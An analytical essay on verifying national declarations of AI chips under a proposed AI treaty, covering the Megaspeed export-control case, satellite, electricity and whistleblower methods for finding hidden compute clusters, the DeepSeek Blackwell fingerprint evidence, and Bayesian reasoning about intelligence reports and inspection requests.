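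The Times also reported that President Trump was briefed on the relationship in 2025 and chose not to act. Trump disputes the timing. Mesa (2026), in *Trump briefed on Jensen Huang spy claim as Nvidia's $25M gift scrutinized*, quotes him as saying he had learned of the allegations "not too long ago" and had not heard of them when he visited China in May. Asked about the memo, Trump said someone might have mentioned it but it had not made much of an impression. On either account, an assessment that intelligence officials considered serious enough to bring to a president produced no visible result for months. An accusation that another state's declaration is incomplete would have to persuade a president in a similar briefing, and that president might be negotiating with the state at the time.

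*US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that four departments had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist for months, but Commerce controlled the list. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at the White House about the delay, though Commerce denies that he did. The Times reported that the case had moved from Commerce to the Justice Department after Nvidia contacted officials about it. According to 黃, Commerce officials say that no senior official told investigators to share information with Nvidia or interfered in the case.

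### The Entity List rule

On 23 November 2026, Commerce filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need an American licence to buy goods subject to US export controls. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that officials will review licence applications with a "presumption of denial", so the listed companies should expect to be refused.

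Commerce justified the listing by citing a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in sending advanced chips to prohibited users or uses. It did not assert that diversion had happened, and it named no chips, routes or final users. The words "or becoming" mean that a company could be listed without having diverted anything. This standard is sensible for an export office deciding whom to supply, since the chips could be gone before there was proof, but it is a poor basis for telling another country that its declaration is false.

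The Entity List rule might justify asking questions, even though it couldn't support a finding. The IAEA could ask North Korea for a special inspection without first proving that it had hidden plutonium. If a verifying body had a similar power, it could ask China whether any Megaspeed hardware had arrived there, and ask Malaysia and Singapore to account for what remained.

The companies deny wrongdoing. Megaspeed has said it follows US and local law, according to ChinaTechNews.com staff in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). It also says that Alice Huang left in August 2025 and that outside lawyers are running an internal investigation. Apex Enterprise Solutions, another company on the list, is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba, which said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues. Singapore's prime minister,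 Lawrence Wong, said investigations there were continuing and that Singapore did not want companies to use it to get round US controls. His government's cooperation is important because the end-use check took place in Singapore.

### Why a flow is not a stock

Smuggling cases show how many chips moved along a route over some period, while a baseline declaration reports the chips a state holds on a given day. Even if the number smuggled were known exactly, the two figures could differ for several reasons.

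Some chips never arrive. The $160 million in the Gatekeeper case includes attempted exports, and the authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Other chips arrive but leave again when a broker resells them to a customer in another country. Analysts can also count the same chips more than once if they pass through several front companies. If three firms each record the sale of the same 1,000 chips, adding up the invoices gives 3,000.

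Chips also break, and the draft treaty would require a state to register even a dead chip sitting in a storeroom. But a chip that its owner scrapped in 2025, years before any treaty, could not be declared, and there may be no record of its disposal. This matters more for older smuggling cases, such as EarthMade's alleged shipments in 2023 and 2024.

Companies headquartered in China can rent computing power from data centres abroad and train a model on thousands of advanced chips without importing any. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule also restricts exports to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing to these companies. An intelligence report that such a company "has" 10,000 chips might be accurate about the computing power it can use but overstate the number of chips in China. An agreement that limited training would still need to cover those chips,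 but the country where they are located would have to declare them.

A state might honestly declare smuggled chips, so proof that chips were smuggled is not proof that they were left out of the declaration. The smugglers broke American law, but the Chinese government could still list the chips with its other chips. It might hesitate, because the list would confirm years of smuggling to the United States.

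The government might not know about smuggled chips. A private company that bought them illegally has good reason to leave them out of any register that American officials could read, especially if it hopes to keep buying foreign equipment. The declaration would then be incomplete even though the state had not decided to hide the chips, and a rival would be wrong to call it a lie.

Procurement intelligence can cover a smaller share of China's chip stock as China makes more of its own chips, because these never pass through a smuggling network. An Nvidia spokesman quoted by TechSpot said that Beijing had consistently promoted domestic alternatives, including Huawei's, and strictly limited imports of Nvidia's data-centre products, though the company had an interest in saying so.

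### A ledger of 20,000 chips

Suppose investigators raid a broker's office and find a ledger recording the delivery of 20,000 AI chips to customers in a state that has since filed its baseline declaration. They want to estimate how many of those chips are missing from the declaration. The percentages below are invented, and the calculation assumes that the ledger is genuine. Each row counts only a share of the chips remaining from the row above.

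| Chips that… | Low share | Chips left | High share | Chips left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| were real deliveries, counted once | 70% | 14,000 | 95% | 19,000 |
| reached the state and stayed there | 60% | 8,400 | 95% | 18,050 |
| escaped scrapping before the register was due | 85% | 7,140 | 98% | 17,689 |
| sat in clusters big enough to declare | 70% | 4,998 | 95% | 16,805 |
| are missing from the register | 50% | 2,499 | 100% | 16,805 |

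The ledger therefore suggests between 2,500 and 16,800 undeclared chips, and taking the midpoint of every row gives about 7,200. The extremes are unlikely if the rows are independent, since every guess would have to err in the same direction. But the rows may not be independent, because a broker who inflated the deliveries to impress investors might also have invented the customers.

Even the low figure would be serious under the draft treaty, because 2,500 H100s in one place could reach the treaty's training limit in about five days. The same chips would probably be much less useful for a single large training run if they were spread across 50 buildings with slow connections between them, although Harack and colleagues are pessimistic about how long that will remain true. The ledger lists customers' names, which might help an analyst tell these situations apart, but a customer's registered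 office may be far from its servers.

Investigators can also use the rows to decide what to investigate next. The last row has the widest spread, a factor of two, and is the only one they could settle without learning more about the smugglers. If the ledger, or the manufacturer's records of the same sales, included serial numbers, the verifying body could compare them with the register. If none were in the register, the bottom of the range would rise from 2,500 to about 5,000. If all of them were, the number of undeclared chips from this ledger would fall to zero, provided the serial numbers were on real machines and not on replicas.

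The second row, on chips that reached the state and stayed there, has the next widest range. Narrowing it would require evidence that the American cases mostly lack, such as signals from a tracker that kept transmitting after delivery or an account from a technician who had installed the servers.

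## Intelligence on hidden AI clusters

Purchase and shipping records seldom show which building smuggled chips ended up in. To find the building, intelligence agencies can study satellite images, look for unusual electricity use, or seek out people who have worked on the site. Images and electricity data can reveal very large data centres but are much less useful for small ones, so agencies depend mostly on people to find those.

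### Chips with an owner but no address

Outside researchers can name the owners of most AI chips but have located only a small share of the chips themselves. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public catalogue of large data centres. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78 per cent) to the companies that owned them, but located the facilities that held only about 3 million (15 per cent). It therefore knew the owner but not the location of at least 12 million chips. Epoch AI searched only for facilities large enough to confirm from public sources, and intelligence agencies with their own satellites have probably located many more.

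The other 4.5 million chips include 1.12 million that Epoch AI could attribute to China but not to a particular company. The remaining 3.36 million belong to other owners, some small companies and some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the 4.5 million. That would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. But a chip with a known owner can still be in an unknown building, so that limit may be too low.

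Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports a much more hopeful estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group thinks the United States and China could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips if they worked together under an agreement. Most chips are in enormous data centres, and customer records would lead to the rest. The estimate is compatible with Epoch AI's 15 per cent, which is the share outsiders have found without either government's help. The 1.5 per cent that the two governments missed would still be about 300,000 chips.

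### What a large site looks like from above

Satellite images cannot show chips under a roof, so Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. It also compares images taken over months or years to find out when builders cleared the land, put on the roofs and finished the site.

Cooling equipment is the most useful of these signs, because almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that the building must remove. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the computers themselves fit into about 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers are unusual on buildings that small. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have one, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do.

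A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers, long boxes that are also found on the roofs of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container, with air conditioners much like those on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings, so an analyst would see nothing unusual in a satellite image of it. Photographs from aircraft are sharper, but they show only the outside, and a state can refuse to let the aircraft in.

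Heat sensors can help show whether a site is running. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a 3.5-metre-resolution thermal satellite image of a bitcoin mine, in which cooling systems and transformers show up as warm. An AI data centre of the same size would also be warm, so a thermal image can show that a building is full of running machines, but not that they are AI chips.

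### The evidence for 10 megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection falls off sharply below that. The figure is based on one open-source analysis from 2025, in which Joshua Clymer built a classifier to distinguish data centres from other buildings in satellite images. In his sample, the classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

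Four misses are very few to base a limit on. A classifier that caught half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about one time in 16. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the size below which the classifier fails could be 4 megawatts or 9. Cooling evidence gives the figure some separate support, since cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers only become economic at 5 to 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

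Searching a country is also harder than recognising a data centre in a picture. Koopmanschap and Barten report the share of data centres that their classifier caught, but not the share of other buildings that it wrongly flagged. If an agency ran such a classifier on 100,000 buildings and it wrongly flagged 1 per cent, analysts would have about 1,000 false leads to check. Epoch AI usually starts from news, rumours or existing databases and then turns to images. It acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that this method can miss obscure sites, and that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of computing power. The smallest data centres it can find in practice may therefore be well above Clymer's 10 megawatts, even in a country that publishes building permits.

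The limit is also on power draw, and the computing capacity that fits under it is growing. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so 10 megawatts would run roughly 7,700 of them. But they cite an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. After three years at that rate, the newest chips would do about four times as much computing per watt, and a 10-megawatt site could hold some 30,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents.

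This means that clusters well above the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents could go undetected. A cluster of 10,000 is more than 600 times that size and could reach the treaty's training limit in just over a day. A cluster of 100, which satellites have almost no chance of finding, would need about four months.

### Electricity, signals and vibrations

AI data centres tend to use a lot of electricity at a steady rate, whereas demand in most commercial buildings falls at night. Scher and colleagues point out that the largest sites also need transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images. Aluminium smelters need similar lines, so inspectors might have to visit the smelters too.

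The number of electricity customers that resemble an AI cluster grows quickly as the cluster gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably too low because it leaves out many in China. The same study estimates 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An agency would also have to rule out paper mills, chemical plants and bitcoin mines, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites. A 1-megawatt cluster uses about as much power as a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse, and millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much as a 0.1-megawatt cluster. A foreign agency may not have the billing records, because they belong to the utility.

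Intercepting a cluster's data traffic is of limited help, because the heavy traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the building, and only modest, occasional transfers need to cross the outside connection. Intercepted messages between people are probably more useful, since a manager arranging a delivery may mention the address, even if the site is small.

Sensors can also pick up vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions from computers and cooling equipment. They have to be close to the building, so Koopmanschap and Barten see them as a way to confirm a suspicion about a site rather than to search for one. They may be most valuable for underground sites, which are hidden from cameras. Analysts can also look for signs of digging, but Scher and Thiergart warn that such methods may not distinguish a data centre from other underground construction.

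All these limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. This is their judgement, not a measurement, and they say the effects of concealment need more study. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, conclude that underwater data centres are a less likely hiding place than underground sites or buildings disguised as ordinary industry, but still pose some risk.

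### Which methods still work for small clusters

In an appendix to their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues rate methods for finding chips in clusters of different sizes. The table below gives some of their ratings for international verification, in which one state checks another. A dash means they did not rate the method as useful at that size.

| H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
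|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | very useful | very useful | somewhat | – | – |
| Electricity monitoring | very useful | very useful | – | – | – |
| Supply-chain records | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| Black-market monitoring | – | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| Whistleblowers | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
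| Human intelligence and interviews | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat |

Whistleblowers are rated the same for every cluster size, but they matter more for small clusters, where images and electricity data stop helping. Black-market monitoring, which covers smugglers, repair shops and informal resellers, is rated useful only for clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer, presumably because a bigger cluster would need more smuggled chips than anyone could easily collect. But Scher and colleagues also think smugglers have probably already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. If so, a state that gathered them could fill a cluster of 100,000, and the dash for black-market monitoring in the column for that size looks too optimistic.

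When a government searches its own territory, the ratings for human sources are roughly reversed. Human intelligence and interviews are rated very useful for finding clusters as small as 100 H100-equivalents, and whistleblowers only somewhat useful. A likely reason is that a government can question people who live under its laws, while a foreign government often has to wait for someone to come forward.

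These ratings are judgements, and Koopmanschap and Barten are less confident about human sources for the smallest sites in the range. Smaller sites employ fewer people and attract less public attention, so there is less for anyone to report. This reasoning seems right, and the effect could be large.

### People who know about a cluster

A technician who has been inside a disguised building knows what it is, and may also know the model and number of the chips, who pays for them and when they arrived. An analyst would need these details to compare the site with a register, and satellite images can't show them.

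Scher and colleagues list AI researchers, data centre operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors among the people who build and run a cluster, but do not estimate their number. Baker and colleagues add the suppliers of a data centre's many other specialised parts. These suppliers' sales documents could reveal a hidden site. The pool of researchers is small enough for an agency to watch part of it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, thinks that thousands or tens of thousands of people work on research relevant to the most advanced AI, and suggests using financial intelligence to look for hiring and chip rentals.

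The chance that someone reports a hidden cluster depends on how many people know about it. Suppose each of them has a 1 in 200 chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is then about 92 per cent if 500 people know (1 − 0.995^500), and about 5 per cent if ten do. The 1 in 200 figure is invented, and the assumption of independence is probably wrong, since a state could choose loyal staff and threaten all of them at once. Many of the 500 would also know that they had worked on a server room but not that it should have been declared. Still, Scher and colleagues expect that even a carefully compartmentalised state project would involve many people, some of whom might talk.

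An intelligence agency has to find and recruit an agent, but a whistleblower chooses to come forward, and the verifying body or a foreign government can make that choice easier. Scher proposes secure and anonymous channels, financial rewards, and asylum that extends to the whistleblower's family. The model for the rewards is a programme at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Large rewards would also give some people a reason to report clusters that do not exist.

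A small enough cluster may have nobody to report it except the person running it. Scher considers clusters smaller than about eight H100-equivalents effectively undetectable, because no known method could reliably find all of them. They still pose a risk, since developers used less computing than that to work out about half of the new algorithmic ideas in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is only twice as high, and one person could run a cluster of that size in an office.

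A state could also split a large project among many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the institute behind the draft treaty, argues that a combination of detection methods would make such an operation very unlikely to stay secret. The argument has some force because every extra site needs its own deliveries, repairs and staff, and one discovery could lead investigators to the others. But it applies to sites working together as a network. If a state left 50 unconnected clusters off its register, the discovery of one would be less likely to expose the rest.

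### DeepSeek and the Blackwell chips

Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a senior Trump administration official said DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which were barred from China. The official said the chips were probably clustered at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China, but would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained them. The article gives no chip count.

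Nvidia declined to comment to Reuters, and DeepSeek did not reply. The Chinese embassy in Washington criticised American export controls in general terms. The Information, a technology news site, had earlier alleged that DeepSeek was using smuggled chips, and Nvidia told the site that it had seen no evidence of this and that "such smuggling seems farfetched", according to TechCentral.ie. In *DeepSeek's 1GW Ulanqab Pivot Signals China's Sovereign Compute Escalation*, Park (2026) wrote in July that DeepSeek had denied the allegations, but did not quote or date the denial.

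DeepSeek released its V4 model on 24 April. Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, reports that Huawei's chips supported it fully. According to eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026), DeepSeek said in its technical report that it had checked one of its methods on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but this does not show which chips trained the model. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* says Nvidia chips did, though they might have been an older generation.

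The first published technical evidence came in November from the researcher Will DePue. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examines the published weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of Chinese models. Before training, developers fill the weights with random values, and the exact values depend partly on the hardware that generates them. DePue recovered traces of these starting values from the finished models and looked for the hardware and settings that would reproduce them. Six models that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies had released since April matched Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper. DePue confirmed the match on real Blackwell chips for two of the six, including a version of V4.

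This is good evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells. As DePue acknowledges, it supports the claim that DeepSeek also trained the model on them but does not prove it, because a developer could create the starting values on one set of chips and train on another. It also doesn't show where the chips were or how many there were. DeepSeek might have rented them in another country, as Alibaba reportedly did from Megaspeed. The official also said the US government expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips, but this sign remained in the weights.

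The Inner Mongolia cluster therefore has not been publicly confirmed. Satellite images of the region might not be enough to confirm it, because DeepSeek is building another large data centre there. TechNode (2026) reports that the company plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in it, to run its models for users rather than to train new ones. An analyst could see a very large data centre's cooling equipment and substations in the images, but not whether the chips inside came from Huawei or Nvidia.

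## Weighing a report against a declaration

A government that receives a report of a hidden cluster has to decide how much to believe it. Checking the register doesn't help, because an undeclared cluster and a nonexistent one would both be missing from it. The government has to combine the report with what it already thought about the declaring state and with the results of any search.

### What one report is worth

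Suppose an analyst, before hearing anything specific, thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a state has an undeclared cluster of 10,000 chips. An informant then reports such a cluster. The analyst puts the chance of getting this report at 30 per cent if the cluster exists and 3 per cent if it doesn't, since informants can be mistaken or make things up. The numbers in this example are invented.

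Among 1,000 states in the same position, 100 would have a cluster, and there would be reports of one in 30 of those. There would also be false reports about 27 of the other 900. Of the 57 reports, 30 are true, so the chance that the cluster exists is now 30/57, or about 53 per cent.

The calculation is quicker with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. The prior odds, from before the report, are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 0.30/0.03, or 10, gives posterior odds of 10 to 9, which is the same probability as before, 53 per cent.

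A report that is ten times more likely if the cluster exists leaves more doubt than many people would expect, because the cluster was unlikely to begin with. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), which explains the mathematics behind software that detects AI-written text, gives a more extreme example. A detector catches 95 out of 100 AI-written essays, but only about 16 per cent of the essays it flags are AI-written, because human essays are far more numerous and it wrongly flags some of them.

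The starting figure therefore matters a great deal. An analyst who began at 1 per cent would reach only 9 per cent after the same report, and one who began at 30 per cent would reach 81 per cent. Two governments that agree about the informant could still disagree about the cluster. There is no record of past declarations from which to set the starting figure, but an analyst might look at how many chips remain untraced and how the state has behaved under other agreements. Writing the figure down before reading the report helps the analyst avoid letting the report influence it and so counting the report twice.

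### One source counted twice

If the same informant sends a second report repeating the first, the chance should stay at 53 per cent. Someone who has already reported a cluster will probably repeat the claim whether or not it is true, so the likelihood ratio of the repetition is about 1. An analyst who treated the second report as independent would multiply the odds by ten again and get 100 to 9, or about 92 per cent. The informant could still add evidence by supplying a new detail that the analyst can check, such as serial numbers that match a manufacturer's records.

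A second informant from the same company is harder to weigh, because the two may have seen the chips separately or heard the same rumour. Suppose the second would back up the first 60 per cent of the time if the cluster exists and 40 per cent of the time if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5, which raises the chance that the cluster exists to about 63 per cent.

Circular reporting happens when one observation reaches an analyst by several routes and looks like several observations. For example, a technician tells one intelligence service about a cluster, and the service passes the story to an ally without naming the technician. The ally writes its own report and sends it back. An official who has read that report mentions it to a journalist, whose article becomes a third account. An analyst who counted these as three independent reports would put the chance that the cluster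 exists above 99 per cent, although only one person claimed to have seen it. This mistake is easy to make when services hide their sources from each other, because the analyst can't see that the reports all come from the same person.

In the DeepSeek case, too, outsiders cannot tell whether the news site and the American official who made the allegations relied on the same people. Will DePue's analysis of the model weights did not depend on an informant, so it adds much more than a third anonymous source would. But a likelihood ratio applies only to a particular claim, and the analysis hardly changes the odds that the chips were in Inner Mongolia.

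Baker and colleagues describe their six layers of verification as largely independent. This is plausible for a sensor on a power cable and an intercepted phone call, but less so for the three layers that depend on people, since one unhappy technician could call a whistleblower line, talk to an inspector and work for a foreign intelligence service. An analyst can keep track of such links with a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which pieces of evidence depend on which. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) applies one to an imaginary arms-control inspection, in which inspectors must judge whether an object is a nuclear weapon without being allowed to see it. The network combines plutonium measurements with the chance that the host has cheated, for instance by tampering with the equipment or substituting another source of plutonium. The probabilities are also invented, and the main benefit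 is probably that people who disagree can find out which number they disagree about.

### When a search finds nothing

After the informant's report, the government searches for the cluster by satellite and finds nothing. Suppose such a search detects 80 per cent of clusters with 10,000 chips, and wrongly flags a building 5 per cent of the time when there is no cluster.

The search would find nothing in 6 of the 30 cases in the earlier count where the report was true, and in about 26 of the 27 where it was false. So if the search finds nothing, the chance that the cluster exists falls to 6 in about 32, or 19 per cent.

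If the informant had described a cluster of 1,000 chips, with the same prior and the same likelihood ratio for the report, an empty search would have been much weaker evidence against the cluster's existence. If the search finds only 10 per cent of clusters that small, the likelihood ratio of an empty search is 0.90/0.95, which is nearly 1, and the chance that the cluster exists falls only from 53 to 51 per cent.

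The 80 per cent detection rate is the figure most open to dispute, because a state that leaves a large cluster off its register will usually try to disguise it. If disguise cut the rate to 30 per cent, finding nothing would lower the chance only to 45 per cent.

The IAEA already limits what it concludes from finding nothing. Some states have accepted only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the basic kind, which gives inspectors few ways to follow up a suspicion about an undeclared site. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the IAEA does not report that these states have no undeclared facilities. It has wider powers to investigate such suspicions in states that have also accepted an additional protocol. A body that verified chip declarations could likewise state the size above which it would probably have found an undeclared cluster, and make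 no claim about smaller ones.

Analysts sometimes make the opposite mistake and treat the absence of evidence as proof of clever concealment, as American analysts did before the Iraq war. The search had a 44 per cent chance of flagging a site, which would have raised the estimate to about 95 per cent, and a 56 per cent chance of finding nothing, which lowers it to 19 per cent. Weighted by their chances, the two results average 53 per cent, the analyst's starting estimate. If both results would have raised the estimate, it should have been higher to begin with. Even if the analyst assumes that any cluster is perfectly concealed, an empty search could leave the estimate unchanged but not raise it.

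Signs of concealment can count against a state because someone has observed them. Photographs of workers burying a North Korean waste store under earth and shrubs, for example, were evidence of hiding. A missing sign can also count against a state when an innocent site would have shown it. Suspicion should grow if a windowless building is supposed to be a cold store but no lorry visits it for a month.

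### A gap in the accounts

In the earlier example, 500,000 chips were sold to a country and its register lists 460,000. The gap of 40,000 shows only that the two sets of records disagree, and does not prove that the state is hiding chips. If errors of 2 per cent in the sales records were normal, an honest state could easily show a gap of 10,000.

The analyst has to estimate how often honest states would show a gap this large. If 20 per cent of honest states and 60 per cent of states with a hidden cluster would show one, the likelihood ratio is 3, and a 10 per cent prior probability of a hidden cluster rises to 25 per cent. That is a good reason to ask the state for an explanation, but the gap doesn't show whether the missing chips sit in four clusters of 10,000 or in 5,000 separate servers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a million or so chips to remain untraced worldwide, which doesn't show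 that anyone has a hidden cluster either.

### Stating probability and confidence

Once analysts have an estimate, they have to put it in words for a minister or a president. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets the rules for this in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive divides probability into seven bands and fixes the terms for each.

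| Range | Term |
|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance |
| 5–20% | very unlikely |
| 20–45% | unlikely |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance |
| 55–80% | likely |
| 80–95% | very likely |
| 95–99% | almost certain |

On this scale the cluster was "very unlikely" before the report and a "roughly even chance" after it. The analyst who counted the informant twice would have called it "very likely". After the empty search it is "very unlikely" again, so a minister who read only the words would not see that its probability has almost doubled, from 10 per cent before the report to 19 per cent now.

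The directive also lets analysts state how much confidence they have in a judgement, which depends on the quality of the sources and the reasoning behind it. In the worked example, the likelihood ratio of 10 was a guess about one informant. If the true ratio could be anywhere from 3 to 30, the chance after the report could be anywhere from 25 to 77 per cent, and the analyst should report a roughly even chance with low confidence. An analyst who reached the same 53 per cent from a dozen well-tested sources would have good reason for more confidence. The two judgements would call for different advice on whether to keep looking.

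Under the directive, analysts must not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers mix them up. They must also describe what might be wrong with a source, including its motives and the possibility of deception, and consider other explanations for the evidence.

The rules on confidence have not worked well. NIU (2024), a paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff, criticizes the directive for never defining confidence levels. The paper was written around 2019 and released five years later. The agencies mostly agreed on the terms "high", "moderate" and "low" but not on how to choose between them. All of them put the quality of the sources first, and some also considered how difficult the question was or how likely deception was. Many analysts seem to have chosen "moderate" by default, so a foreign government would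 learn little from the phrase "moderate confidence" in an American assessment.

Percentages would be clearer, and the Defense Intelligence Agency tried them in two of its main series of reports in January 1976. An article published by the CIA links the experiment partly to dissatisfaction with the intelligence reaching the White House. According to NIU, the agency also used letters to show its confidence in the source material, but later dropped the scheme.

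### How often the estimates are right

An analyst is well calibrated if about 70 per cent of the claims they call 70 per cent likely turn out to be true. Studies differ on how well calibrated intelligence and security officials are.

The most discouraging results come from *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), which covers 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. They made 63,130 judgements, mostly about current facts such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they thought 90 per cent likely were true only 57 per cent of the time, and those they called "almost certain" were true 68 per cent of the time. Of the officials, 96 per cent would have scored better if they had been less sure of every answer.

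Friedman also found a bias towards believing whatever the question proposed. He asked some officials for the chance that one terrorist group had killed more civilians than another, and asked others about the reverse. Across 280 such questions, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110 per cent instead of 100. An analyst who is asked only whether a warehouse holds AI chips may therefore lean towards yes. It would be better to ask the analyst for the chance of each possibility, such as an AI cluster, a bitcoin mine or a cold store, and require the answers to add up to 100 per cent.

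*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) found almost the opposite. It scored 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian government intelligence unit, and 94 per cent of them gave events that happened a probability above 50 per cent or events that didn't happen a probability below it. The analysts were underconfident, especially on difficult questions and those most important to policy. A simple correction, which changed a forecast of 75 per cent to 90, for example, cut the average gap between forecasts and outcomes from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), again found good calibration and too little confidence.

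The difference probably arises because Friedman's officials answered a survey quickly, while the Canadian forecasts came from written assessments by specialists. If so, the greater danger may lie with the people who read an assessment and decide what to do about it, since they are more likely to rely on instinct. A short warning might help them, because officials in Friedman's study who spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence gave noticeably better answers.

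Neither study is about hidden weapons programmes. The nearest evidence is in Miller's online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, which scores American estimates of whether countries intended to build nuclear weapons. Judgements stated as certain were right 43 per cent of the time in 1957 and 1958 (14 judgements) and 94 per cent of the time between 1960 and 1966 (31 judgements). The samples are small, but the improvement is large, and Miller doubts that new satellites explain it, since they mostly photographed other countries. Most of the early errors were predictions of weapons programmes that never came. Analysts might make the same mistake in the first years of a chip agreement, when they have never assessed a register before and may expect the worst.

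Those analysts might also be slow to learn whether their estimates were right. Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy. Doing so would be even harder for estimates about hidden clusters, which can't be checked unless someone inspects the building.

### When to ask for access

A government can ask to inspect a site without believing that a cluster exists there, as long as it believes that asking is worth the risk. That depends on how bad it would be to ask when there is no cluster, and how bad it would be not to ask when there is one.

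A needless request wastes the inspectors' time, may expose a source, and makes the next request less credible. It may also provoke the other side into making requests of its own. Leaving a real cluster alone could be far worse, since its owner could use it for a banned training run. Call the cost of a needless request F, the cost of a missed cluster M, and the probability of the cluster p. Asking is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which works out as

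p > F / (F + M).

If missing an undeclared cluster would do four times as much harm as making a needless request, the government should make the request whenever the chance that such a cluster exists is above 20 per cent. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the threshold would be 50 per cent.

The same rule is standard in signal detection, where engineers decide whether a faint signal is real. *Unsupervised Semi-Parametric Plug-in Likelihood-Ratio Detection for Covert Communications* (2026) states it as a threshold for the likelihood ratio, equal to the prior odds against the signal multiplied by F/M. For the 10,000-chip cluster, the threshold is 9 × 1/4, or 2.25. The informant's report and the empty search together have a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, which is slightly too low to justify asking.

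A government needs to be surer before taking some steps than others. A needless confidential question to the other government does little harm, and if missing a real cluster would be 20 times worse, a 5 per cent chance that the cluster exists is enough to justify asking. A false public accusation might do three times as much harm as keeping quiet about a real cluster, and the government should then wait until it is at least 75 per cent sure. The 1,000-chip cluster still has a 51 per cent chance of existing after the search, but a government might reasonably set a higher threshold for it because missing a cluster of that size would do less damage.

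A low threshold also means that many inspections will find nothing. If a government asked for access every time its estimate was exactly 20 per cent, and its estimates were well calibrated, inspectors would find nothing four times out of five. The parties would need to accept this in advance. Otherwise, each request that led to an empty building would look like a false accusation.

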